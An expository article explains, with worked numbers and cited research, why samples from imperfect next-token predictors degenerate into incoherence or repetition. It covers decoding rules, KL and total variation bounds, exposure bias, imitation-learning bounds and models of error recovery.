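# Why samples from an imperfect next-token predictor drift away from human text

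## Predicting the next token and generating from the predictions

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Developers fit it to a very large body of human writing and judge it by how much probability it gave to the words people wrote. The same program can generate text by picking a continuation using its own probabilities, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again from the longer text. Chatbots generate text this way, as do "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

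Long texts generated by this loop depart from human text in opposite ways, depending on how the program picks each token. Drawing at random according to the model's probabilities tends to produce text that loses coherence, while always taking the most likely token tends to produce repetition. This is surprising because the same model may predict human text very well one token at a time.

### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

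Models work in tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words are usually one token, and rare words are usually split into several. The tokens so far are called the prefix. A special end token marks where a text stops.

Language modelling idealises the training texts as draws from one probability distribution over whole texts, called the text distribution, or p. Nobody can write p down. It covers whatever the data cover, so it gives some probability to misprints and product listings as well as to good prose. A language model is a distribution of the same kind. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines it as a distribution over complete strings, and the probability of a prefix as the total probability of all the strings that begin with it.

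Next-token probabilities follow from that definition. The probability of "cold" after "The soup was" is the probability of the prefix "The soup was cold" divided by the probability of the prefix "The soup was". Multiply such ratios along a text and everything cancels except the probability of the whole. This is the chain rule:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n,\text{end}) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\,p(\text{end}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

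For the text "The soup was cold.", the factors might be 0.05 for "The", 0.001 for "soup", 0.2 for "was", 0.25 for "cold", 0.4 for the full stop and 0.1 for the end token. Multiplying them gives the text a probability of one in ten million. The rule is an identity, so the left-to-right product is correct however the text was written, even if the author wrote the last sentence first.

### Teacher forcing and log loss

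During training, the model predicts each token of a human text from the tokens before it. Its own predictions never enter the context, so if it gives "hot" most of the probability where the author wrote "cold", the next prefix still contains "cold". Researchers call this teacher forcing, a name that *Professor Forcing* (2016) traces to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989.

The quantity that training pushes down is the log loss, the average negative log probability of the actual next token. Writing q for the model and N for the number of tokens in the training texts, it is, in the form that Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, also give it,

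$$L(q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{texts}}\ \sum_{t}\ \log q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A token with probability 0.25 adds 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the sum, and one with probability 0.02 adds 3.91.

Lowering this number brings q closer to p because the expected loss is lowest only when the two match. Suppose that after some prefix people write "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent. A model that predicts exactly those proportions has an expected loss of 0.611 nats. A model that splits the probability evenly gets 0.693, and an overconfident model that predicts 90 and 10 gets 0.765. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the true distribution gives the best expected score, and *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) states this property for the log score in general. The lowest achievable loss here is above zero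 because people's choices vary, and the overconfident model's excess of 0.154 nats over that minimum is its KL divergence from the true distribution.

By the chain rule, the token losses along a text add up to the negative log probability of the whole text, so minimizing them fits the model to whole texts. A model that reached the lowest possible expected loss at every step would match the text distribution, including its long-range structure.

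Real training falls short of this ideal in two ways. Developers have a finite corpus instead of p, and *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) notes that lowering the loss on it amounts to lowering the cross-entropy between the model and the training data. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce its training set, so how well a model predicts new text depends on how it generalises. The loss is also averaged only over prefixes of human text. After a prefix that no human text contains, p does not define a next-token distribution, so *Estimating Great Expectations* adopts the convention that the text ends there.

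### The generation loop

To generate, a program runs the trained model as follows.

1. It starts from a prefix, which may be a user's prompt or just a token that marks the beginning of a text.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. A decoding rule turns these probabilities into one chosen token.
4. The program appends that token to the prefix.
5. It goes back to step 2, and stops when the chosen token is the end token or when the text reaches a set length, the horizon T.

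The model's parameters stay fixed throughout. Nothing in the prefix marks which tokens a person wrote and which came out of step 3.

Almost all the freedom in generating text is in the choice of decoding rule. Suppose the prefix is "The soup was" and the vocabulary has only five tokens. The second column below gives the model's probability for each token, and the later columns give its chance of selection under the common decoding rules. "Tuesday" has a probability of 2 per cent because of sentences such as "The soup was Tuesday's special."

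| Next token | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.350 | 0.667 | 0.510 | 1 |
| cold | 0.25 | 0.183 | 0.248 | 0.333 | 0.255 | 0 |
| good | 0.15 | 0.066 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.153 | 0 |
| salty | 0.08 | 0.019 | 0.140 | 0 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.070 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain sampling draws from the model's probabilities as they stand.

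Sampling at temperature τ means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to one before drawing a token. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and temperatures above 1 flatten it. A temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged, so plain sampling is also called sampling at temperature 1.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens, or lowers their probability, before the next token is drawn. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because no single k suits every prefix. Dozens of adjectives may be reasonable after "The soup was", so a small k makes the text bland. A large k lets in nonsense after "The United States of", where hardly more than one word is reasonable.

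Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always yields the same text. It is the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches zero. Beam search, a related method, tracks several candidate continuations at once to find one with a high overall probability.

### What it means to draw from the text distribution

Under plain sampling, the probability of generating a given text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. By the chain rule, this product is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes sampling from the model's distribution over strings as sampling one token at a time until the end token comes up. If the model's predictions equal those of the text distribution after every prefix that can occur,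 the model generates each text with exactly the probability it has in the text distribution. No reader or detector could then tell generated texts from new human texts better than chance, because the total variation distance between the two sources is zero.

Whether a text is a draw from the data distribution depends on the procedure that produced it, not on the text itself. Being a draw also doesn't make a text good, since a perfect predictor under plain sampling would produce spam, misprints and dull paragraphs as often as they occur in the data.

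The other rules break the equality even when the predictor is perfect. Suppose truncation removes 2 per cent of the probability at every step, as top-p does in the table. Then only about 1.8 per cent (0.98²⁰⁰) of 200-token human texts consist entirely of tokens the rule allows, and truncated sampling can never produce the rest. Greedy decoding leaves only one continuation per prompt.

Truncation can even change how the remaining texts rank by probability, because the program rescales separately at each prefix. Gareev and colleagues illustrate this with an alphabet of four symbols, strings of length two and top-k with k = 2. In their example, the model gives "ab" a higher probability than "ba", but decoding makes "ba" more likely. To show how with invented numbers, suppose the first symbol is "a" with probability 0.5 and "b" with probability 0.4, "b" follows "a" with probability 0.40, and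 "a" follows "b" with probability 0.45. The model then gives "ab" a probability of 0.20 and "ba" 0.18. If the two tokens that top-k keeps after "a" have a total probability of 0.80, and the two it keeps after "b" only 0.65, rescaling raises "ba" more. The decoded probabilities are 0.28 for "ab" and 0.31 for "ba". In the Pythia models that Gareev and colleagues ran, the same rescaling applies to a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens.

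### The two opposite failures

Actual models are not perfect predictors. Take the invented opening "The harbour museum reopened on Saturday after two years of repairs." Plain sampling from an imperfect model might continue it like this:

> Visitors can see the restored lifeboat and a set of charts from the 1890s. The charts, which the lifeboat's widow sold to Norway, are taller in winter. Councillor Penn said the repairs had voted twice. For best results rinse the Norway under cold volts and return to parish.

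The first sentence would pass in a local newspaper. Then "widow" turns up where "crew" or "owner" belonged, the next words carry on from it, and by the end the passage is not about anything. Greedy decoding from the same opening might give:

> The museum is open from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. The museum is open from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekends. The museum is open from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekends. The museum is open from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekends.

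Here every sentence is fine, but the text no longer progresses. Such collapse, whether into repetition, blandness or incoherence, is called degeneration.

Holtzman and colleagues measured both failures in GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from the openings of web documents and computed the perplexity of each kind of text under the model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so less predictable text has a higher perplexity. Human text scored 12.38. Plain samples were much less predictable, at 22.73, and greedy text was much more predictable, at 1.50. The researchers also counted the passages that ended in a loop, meaning that a phrase occurred at least three times in a row at the end. Loops ended 73.66 per cent of the greedy passages, compared with 0.28 per cent of the human ones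 and 0.22 per cent of the plain samples.

GPT-2 is old and small, but later models show the same two failures. *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (2024) reports that the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 repeats itself heavily under greedy decoding. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models and found that all of them looped at low temperature. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses, compared with 4 per cent for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on.

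Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B continue Wikipedia passages, and sorted excerpts by the model's uncertainty while it produced them. The excerpts with the highest uncertainty are incoherent, and one turns into scraps of web code. Those in the middle read well, and those with the lowest uncertainty repeat themselves or copy training text word for word. People who use chatbots seldom see the worst of this, because providers truncate the distribution, lower the temperature or train the model further on instructions. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperature and instruction training generally make generation more stable but increase log loss on human text.

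A perfect predictor under plain sampling would ramble exactly as often as people do, so a model that rambles more must have some of its probabilities wrong. The errors could be small, since *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) points out that in the worst case even a small prediction error does little to constrain what the model generates. A loop under greedy decoding does not by itself prove anything about the predictor, because greedy output is not a sample from the text distribution.

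Researchers attribute the same outputs to different causes. Arora and colleagues point to exposure bias, the mismatch between the human prefixes used in training and the model's own prefixes in generation. Holtzman and colleagues attribute looping to the search for the most probable text, and incoherence to the thousands of unlikely tokens to which the model gives slightly too much probability. Pipis and colleagues trace looping to errors in learning. They argue that the small model could not loop so much more than its teacher if it had learned the teacher's distribution perfectly. Other work, which Arora and colleagues cite and dispute, reports that models recover from bad prefixes unaided, so the damage stays small. These accounts leave open whether the drift comes from the prefixes used in training, the fit of the model, its response to its own mistakes once they are in the prefix, or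 the rule that picks the token.

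## How small per-token errors add up over a whole text

A model that is slightly wrong about every token has a thousand chances to make a mistake in a thousand-token text. How far its samples drift from human text depends partly on how the small errors add up and partly on how the model continues after a visible mistake. Separating these two effects requires a measure of distance between distributions over whole texts.

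### Two measures of distance

The KL divergence has already appeared as the excess loss of the overconfident model that predicted tea and coffee. In general, it is the expected log ratio of the true probability to the model's probability, averaged over texts drawn from the text distribution p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero only when p and q are identical, and it has no upper limit. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. When people choose tea 70 per cent of the time and the model predicts 90 per cent, the forward divergence, KL(p‖q), is 0.154 nats, and the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), is 0.116 nats.

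The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\max_{A}\,|p(A)-q(A)|$$

An event here is any yes-or-no property of a text, such as "ends in a loop" or "mentions Norway". For tea and coffee, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. If a text is equally likely to come from a person or from the model, the best possible judge guesses its source correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2. At a distance of 0.22, that judge is right 61 per cent of the time.

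The total variation distance also limits any loss of quality. If a score rates every text between 0 and 1, the average score of the samples can be at most that distance below the average for human text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of this form for scores such as coherence or the correctness of code, using a related measure called Hellinger distance.

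### The whole-text divergence is a sum over human prefixes

By the chain rule, p(x) and q(x) are both products of next-token probabilities. The logarithm of their ratio is therefore a sum with one term per token:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Here x_{<t} stands for the prefix before position t. To get the KL divergence, average this sum over texts drawn from p. Hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token, and the term at position t becomes the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. What remains is an average over prefixes, and since the texts came from p, so did the prefixes:

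$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The divergence between the model and the text distribution over a whole text equals the sum of the expected excess losses at each token, whether or not errors at different positions are related. A model with an average excess loss of 0.001 nats per token therefore has a divergence of exactly 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a synthetic graph-reasoning task. They knew the task's true distribution, so they could measure the divergence directly, and they found that its value at the end of training rose in proportion to sequence length.

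Nobody can compute the sum for natural text, because p is unknown. Log loss gives only an upper bound on the divergence, as Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, because it includes the unavoidable uncertainty about what people will write. Comparing two models' log losses also gives a lower bound on the weaker model's divergence, because the unavoidable part is the same for both and cancels. The paper lists test perplexities of 29.8 and 28.1 for two models of the same large corpus. If both figures refer to the same test words, the weaker model's log loss is 0.059 nats per word higher, so its divergence from the text distribution is at least that large.

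Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence into a limit on total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

At 0.001 nats per token, the error adds up to 0.1 nats over 100 tokens, so the total variation distance is at most 0.22. Over 2,000 tokens it adds up to 2 nats and the limit rises to 1, which is already the largest value the distance can take. For the weaker of the two models above, the inequality stops being useful after about 34 words.

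In *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, Canonne (2022) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound instead, which replaces the right-hand side with √(1 − e^(−KL)) and always stays below 1. This is useful in proofs but guarantees little about text, since 2 nats still allow a distance of 0.93. A bound on the diversity of samples becomes uninformative even sooner. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove that the probability of two independent samples coinciding differs from the same probability for human text by at most the square root of the KL divergence. At 0.001 nats per token, that bound reaches 1 at 1,000 tokens.

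Even when the bound guarantees nothing, the samples can still be good, because the KL divergence can be huge when the total variation distance is tiny. Suppose 1 per cent of texts are of a type missing from the training data, and the fitted model gives that type zero probability but is otherwise right. The KL divergence is then infinite, and the total variation distance is 0.01. Chen and colleagues use a two-outcome example of this kind. In their graph task, the divergence grew with length, but the share of correct responses to which a model gave far too little probability did not, so drawing many samples and keeping the best one still worked.

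### Errors that add up without affecting one another

Suppose the text is a sequence of fair coin tosses, and the model gives heads a probability of 0.51. The divergence per toss is ½ log(1/(1 − 4 × 0.01²)), or 0.0002 nats. Canonne works out how many tosses it takes to tell two such coins apart.

After 10,000 tosses, the fair coin produces 5,000 heads on average and the model 5,100, each with a standard deviation of about 50. The best way to tell them apart is to check whether a sequence has more than 5,050 heads. About 16 per cent of the fair coin's sequences and 84 per cent of the model's do, so the two distributions are 0.68 apart, compared with 0.08 after 100 tosses. The gap in expected heads grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the random spread grows only with its square root, so the gap eventually exceeds the random spread.

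The tosses are independent, and the model is as accurate on the last toss as on the first. A language model that uses commas slightly too often makes the same kind of error. A detector would catch this given enough text, but the tenth page would read no worse than the first. The total variation distance over a long text can therefore be large even if the samples never deteriorate.

Readers are more likely to notice a different kind of error, a token that no human would write in that position. Suppose a model matches the text distribution except that it gives such a token probability 0.001 at every step and scales every other probability down to 0.999 of its correct value to make room. On human text, this raises its log loss by −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, per token, which would be very hard to notice in a total of 2 or 3 nats.

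A 1,000-token sample avoids the stray token with probability 0.999^1000, which is 0.37. The other 63 per cent of samples contain at least one. (The argument that long outputs must fail because the chance of a flawless text is (1 − e)^n, where e is the error rate and n the length, starts from the same arithmetic.)

How common can faults become for a given divergence? Take any event that never occurs in human text, and let a be the share of samples in which it does occur. Reduce every text to a yes or a no, according to whether the event occurs in it. By a result called the data-processing inequality, discarding detail in this way can't increase the KL divergence. Human texts now always give "no", and the model gives "no" with probability 1 − a, so the divergence between the answers is −log(1 − a). That cannot exceed the total divergence K between the whole texts, and rearranging gives

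$$a\le 1-e^{-K}$$

The stray-token model reaches this limit exactly, so no tighter limit follows from the forward divergence alone. The limit is somewhat higher for events that people occasionally produce. When K is 0.1 nats, an event absent from human text can occur in at most 9.5 per cent of samples, while an event found in 1 per cent of human texts can occur in up to about 13 per cent.

*On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound* (Koolen, 2020) uses the same reduction to a yes-or-no outcome to find the tightest upper bound on total variation distance for a given KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality comes close to this bound only when the divergence is near zero. The table compares the bounds for a model with an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token.

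| Tokens | Total divergence K (nats) | Pinsker limit on distance | Bretagnolle–Huber limit on distance | Largest share of samples with an event absent from human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1 (no information) | 0.93 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 5 | no information | 0.997 | 99.3% |

In both example models, errors accumulate without making later errors more likely. The stray-token model is as likely to produce a stray token after ten earlier ones as after none. Most of its 1,000-token samples contain at least one stray token, but on average only one token in 1,000 is stray.

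### Errors that lead to further errors

A real model conditions each prediction on its own earlier output, so errors may also compound, with one stray token making later mistakes more likely. In the invented museum passage, the text introduces a "lifeboat's widow" and then has her sell the charts to Norway.

A chain with two states shows how much this matters. The text is either on track or derailed. While it is on track, the model writes like a human, except that each token has a 0.001 probability of being something no human would write, which derails the text. While the text is derailed, every token is faulty, and the text gets back on track with probability r per token.

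If r is zero, a derailed text never recovers, and 63 per cent of samples have derailed by step 1,000. Braverman and colleagues use a model of this type to show that their worst-case bound on the entropy of generated text cannot be improved in general. Their model samples from the true distribution, but at each step it has a one-in-T chance of switching permanently to uniformly random words, where T is the length of the text.

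Now let r be 0.1, so that a derailment lasts ten tokens on average. The share d of derailed samples levels off when as many samples derail as recover at each token, which means 0.001 × (1 − d) = 0.1 × d. This gives d = 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent, however long the text runs.

| Recovery rate r | Average length of a derailment | Samples derailed at step 1,000 | Average number of faulty tokens in 1,000 |
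|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 token | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 tokens | 1% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 tokens | 9% | 83 |
| 0 | rest of the text | 63% | 368 |

The four models are equal on three measures, but a reader would find one nearly flawless and another unusable. Each model's log loss on human text is 0.001 nats per token above the minimum, which adds up to a KL divergence of 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. The total variation distance over that length is 0.63, because 63 per cent of the samples from each model contain at least one derailment and the rest follow the text distribution exactly.

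The recovery rate also determines how the number of faulty tokens grows with length. Without recovery, a sample contains about 5 faulty tokens after 100 steps and 19 after 200, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number while derailments are still uncommon. The same pattern underlies the quadratic bound in imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert. With a recovery rate r of 0.1, the number of faulty tokens soon grows only in proportion to length.

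The dispute over compounding is therefore largely about r, the recovery rate. Two people can agree on the model's log loss and on how often it makes a first mistake, but disagree about whether long samples become unreadable because they assume recovery rates that differ by a factor of a hundred. The chain is a simplification, since real text can be slightly off without being wholly derailed. The derailment rate may also rise when old mistakes remain in the context, even after the text has returned to normal. A high recovery rate would then help less than the table suggests.

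### Why log loss does not measure recovery

Like the log loss, the forward divergence gives no weight to prefixes that no human would write. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) state the chain rule for KL divergence with the corresponding convention that next-step distributions after events of probability zero can be anything. A model could continue a prefix that no human would write with fluent prose or with random characters, and its log loss on human text would be the same.

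A trained model uses the same parameters to predict the next token after any prefix, so what it learns from human text carries over to some extent and its behaviour on such prefixes is not arbitrary. Human text also contains misprints and abrupt changes of subject, after which the writer usually carries on normally. Models with lower log loss may well recover better, but this would depend on how networks generalise and does not follow from the definition of the loss.

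Exchanging p and q gives the reverse divergence, which averages over prefixes written by the model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) uses a sum of this form as the objective for on-policy distillation, which trains a "student" model to match a "teacher" model on texts the student itself has written. The method works because the teacher can give next-token probabilities after any prefix, however strange, which a collection of human text cannot do.

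The exchange also changes which errors are penalised most. *E²-OPSD* (2026) explains that the forward divergence heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something the target distribution contains, while the reverse divergence heavily penalises it for placing probability where the target has almost none. Stray tokens are the second kind of error, so the forward divergence penalises them only lightly. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) notes that the reverse divergence is infinite whenever the model can produce a token to which the target gives zero probability, which includes any stray token that people never write.

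The comparison becomes finite if people write the stray token once in a billion positions, while the model still writes it once in a thousand. The forward divergence stays at 0.001 nats per token. The reverse divergence is about 0.001 × log(1,000,000) − 0.001, or 0.013 nats, roughly thirteen times as large, without counting any errors that follow the stray token.

Suppose the model can also derail, and each prediction from a derailed prefix adds 5 nats on average. Over 1,000 tokens, the reverse divergence is about 1,850 nats without recovery and about 62 nats with a recovery rate of 0.1. The forward divergence is about 1 nat in both cases, because the prefixes where the models with and without recovery differ almost never occur in human text. To estimate a recovery rate, researchers have to let the model generate text, or insert faults into human prefixes, and then judge the continuation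 using some substitute for p.

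## The view that training only on human-written prefixes causes the drift

An early explanation of drift is that the model is trained on human-written prefixes, a method called teacher forcing, but generates text from prefixes it wrote itself. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) argued in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that one early mistake can put a model in a state it never encountered in training, where its next choices are likely to be bad too, so the mistakes multiply. Later that year, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named the problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model to the data and never to its own predictions.

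Both groups used recurrent networks, which compress the text so far into a vector that they update after every word. Their texts were short: image captions, translated sentences and headlines of about ten words. The argument also applies to current models and longer texts if "state" means the whole prefix.

The mismatch can cause drift only if the predictor already makes errors, because a perfect predictor would never sample a prefix that people don't write. In the two-state chain above, proponents of the exposure bias explanation expect a low recovery rate, because training doesn't teach the model to return to normal text.

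### The quadratic bound from imitation learning

Behaviour cloning, a method used in robotics, has the same problem. An engineer records an expert driving, trains a program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, and then lets the program drive. A small steering error takes the car towards the verge, where the expert never went, so the recordings don't show what to do there.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Suppose that the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability e, averaged over the states the expert visits, and that a single step can cost at most 1. Writing J for the expected total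 cost over T steps,

$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2e$$

Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states that the expert visits. The chance that it makes a mistake during the task is therefore at most Te. After that mistake, the training error gives no information about the learner's behaviour, so the proof assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²e.

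The worst case can happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner with error rate e on correct inputs makes, on average,

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e}+\frac12$$

mistakes when it reads its own output. This is what happens, for instance, if the task is to copy the previous bit and the learner miscopies with probability e. One slip makes every later bit wrong until another slip happens to put it right. With e at 0.001, the learner makes one mistake in 1,000 steps if someone supplies the correct previous bit each time, and 284 if it relies on its own. Over shorter texts the number of mistakes grows nearly with the square of the length, as in the two-state chain without recovery.

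The copying learner, however, copies a wrong bit as reliably as a right one, and its 284 mistakes come from a single slip on average. They all count as errors when there is one correct sequence. But if the texts to imitate were rows of identical bits, with half of the rows all ones and half all zeros, a reader would notice only one oddity, at the slip. The quadratic bound measures disagreement with the expert under a loss that someone has defined, and how much of that loss reflects a difference from human text depends on the case.

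### DAgger and the need for an expert

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects training data wherever the learner actually goes:

1. Train the learner on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

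With enough rounds, one of the learners has an extra cost of at most uTe′ plus a constant. Here e′ is the lowest average error that any single learner of the chosen type could have reached on the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The term u comes from comparing two runs in which the learner acts for a while and then hands over to the expert, with the handover one step later in the second. The runs can differ only if the learner and expert disagree at that step, and then by at most u. A chain of T such comparisons leads from a run by the expert alone to a run by the learner alone.

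The growth is linear in T only if u stays small, so the expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If one mistake ruins everything after it, u is of order T and the growth is quadratic again. DAgger also needs an expert that can say what to do in situations the learner gets into. Ross and colleagues had such an expert for both video games they tested, a human player for kart racing and a near-optimal planner for Super Mario Bros.

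### Measuring the excess error in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues applied this theory to language. The prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and appending the token to the prefix gives the next state. Teacher forcing is then behaviour cloning with log loss.

Several next tokens are usually acceptable, so counting disagreements would make little sense. Arora and colleagues instead compare the model q with an oracle o, which stands in for the text distribution. Let ε be the average KL divergence between their next-token distributions on the oracle's prefixes. The "regret" R is the total over l tokens when the model writes the prefixes:

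$$R(l)=\sum_{t\le l}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(o(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

This combines the two divergences in the previous section. The prefixes come from the model, as in the reverse divergence, but the comparison at each prefix is in the forward direction.

If errors did not accumulate, R would equal lε. Under the quadratic bound, R can be at most l²ε. The excess error is the percentage by which R exceeds lε. Arora and colleagues treat lε as a minimum, though R could in principle fall below it, for example if the model and oracle agree closely once a loop has begun.

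They tested the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Their oracle was another GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The tested model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from the same collection, up to a length of 512 tokens.

| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences | Distinct tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 69.72% | 0.809 | 10,966 |
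| Greedy | 60.96% | 0.899 | 7,833 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 48.71% | 0.222 | 22,582 |
| Plain sampling | 39.37% | 0.188 | 23,729 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35.37% | 0.169 | 26,251 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 24.75% | 0.156 | 25,225 |
| Human text | – | 0.027 | 28,739 |

The accumulated error grew faster than the length of the text, and Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic. But the model was on average only 1.39 times as far from the oracle on its own prefixes as on human ones, an excess of 39 per cent, whereas the quadratic limit would have allowed several hundred times as far. If the excess kept growing in proportion to length, it would eventually make up most of the error, but at this length most of the error under plain sampling is error the model also makes on human prefixes.

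Arora and colleagues then link the excess to text quality. They reason that the decoding rule does not affect ε, so the better text from some rules must come from less accumulation of error. But a decoding rule also changes the text directly, so this evidence doesn't show that training only on human-written prefixes makes greedy text repetitive.

Sampling at temperature 1.2 gives the lowest excess error of all the rules, which is surprising because flattening the distribution lets in more unlikely tokens, and these should produce stranger prefixes and more accumulated error. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps the text away from the most likely tokens and the degenerate contexts they lead to. The measure may also detect repetition better than incoherence. Ranking the rules in the table by excess error gives almost the same order as ranking them by repetition, and two models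 related to the same GPT-2 may well make similar predictions about what follows scrambled text, however unlike human writing that text is.

Perplexity does not measure how errors accumulate, because it averages over human-written prefixes only. In the GPT-2 experiment, its logarithm, the log loss, had a correlation of 0.9997 with ε but only 0.4003 with the regret per token. The first correlation follows almost directly from the definition, since ε is the log loss minus a constant when the oracle is right. The second is more informative, but Arora and colleagues computed it across different text lengths for one model, so it shows only that log loss is a poor guide to how error builds up along a text. Finding out whether models with lower log loss drift less would require comparing models.

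The measure is better justified in distillation, where the teacher model is the target by definition. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the excess error with the teacher as the oracle, following an adaptation by Gu and colleagues, and plots it against the length of the generated text to compare training methods. A low value means that the student stays close to the teacher on text the student generates, but the measure does not include the teacher's own distance from human text.

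### The chance of a flawless text

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the best-known version of the argument that errors compound. If each token is wrong with probability e, all n tokens are right with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as the text gets longer. With an error rate of 1 per cent, 37 per cent of 100-token texts have no errors, but only 0.004 per cent of 1,000-token texts do. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument in order to dispute it.

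The formula (1 − e)^n assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no way to correct an error. Independence matters less, because the formula still gives an upper limit on the probability that all n tokens are correct, as long as a text that is correct so far has at least a probability e of going wrong at the next token. The assumption about correction matters a great deal, because a reasoning model that corrects a wrong sum can still reach the right answer.

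Arbuzov and colleagues mainly attack the constant rate. They divide the tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They suppose that the error rate of the ordinary tokens goes to zero as context builds up, and that k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than n, the length of the text. For example, a text of 10,000 tokens might have a 1 per cent error rate on key tokens and no errors elsewhere. If k is the square root of n, which is 100, the text is correct 37 per cent of the time. If the task never needs more than 50 key tokens, the figure is 61 per cent, however long the text becomes.

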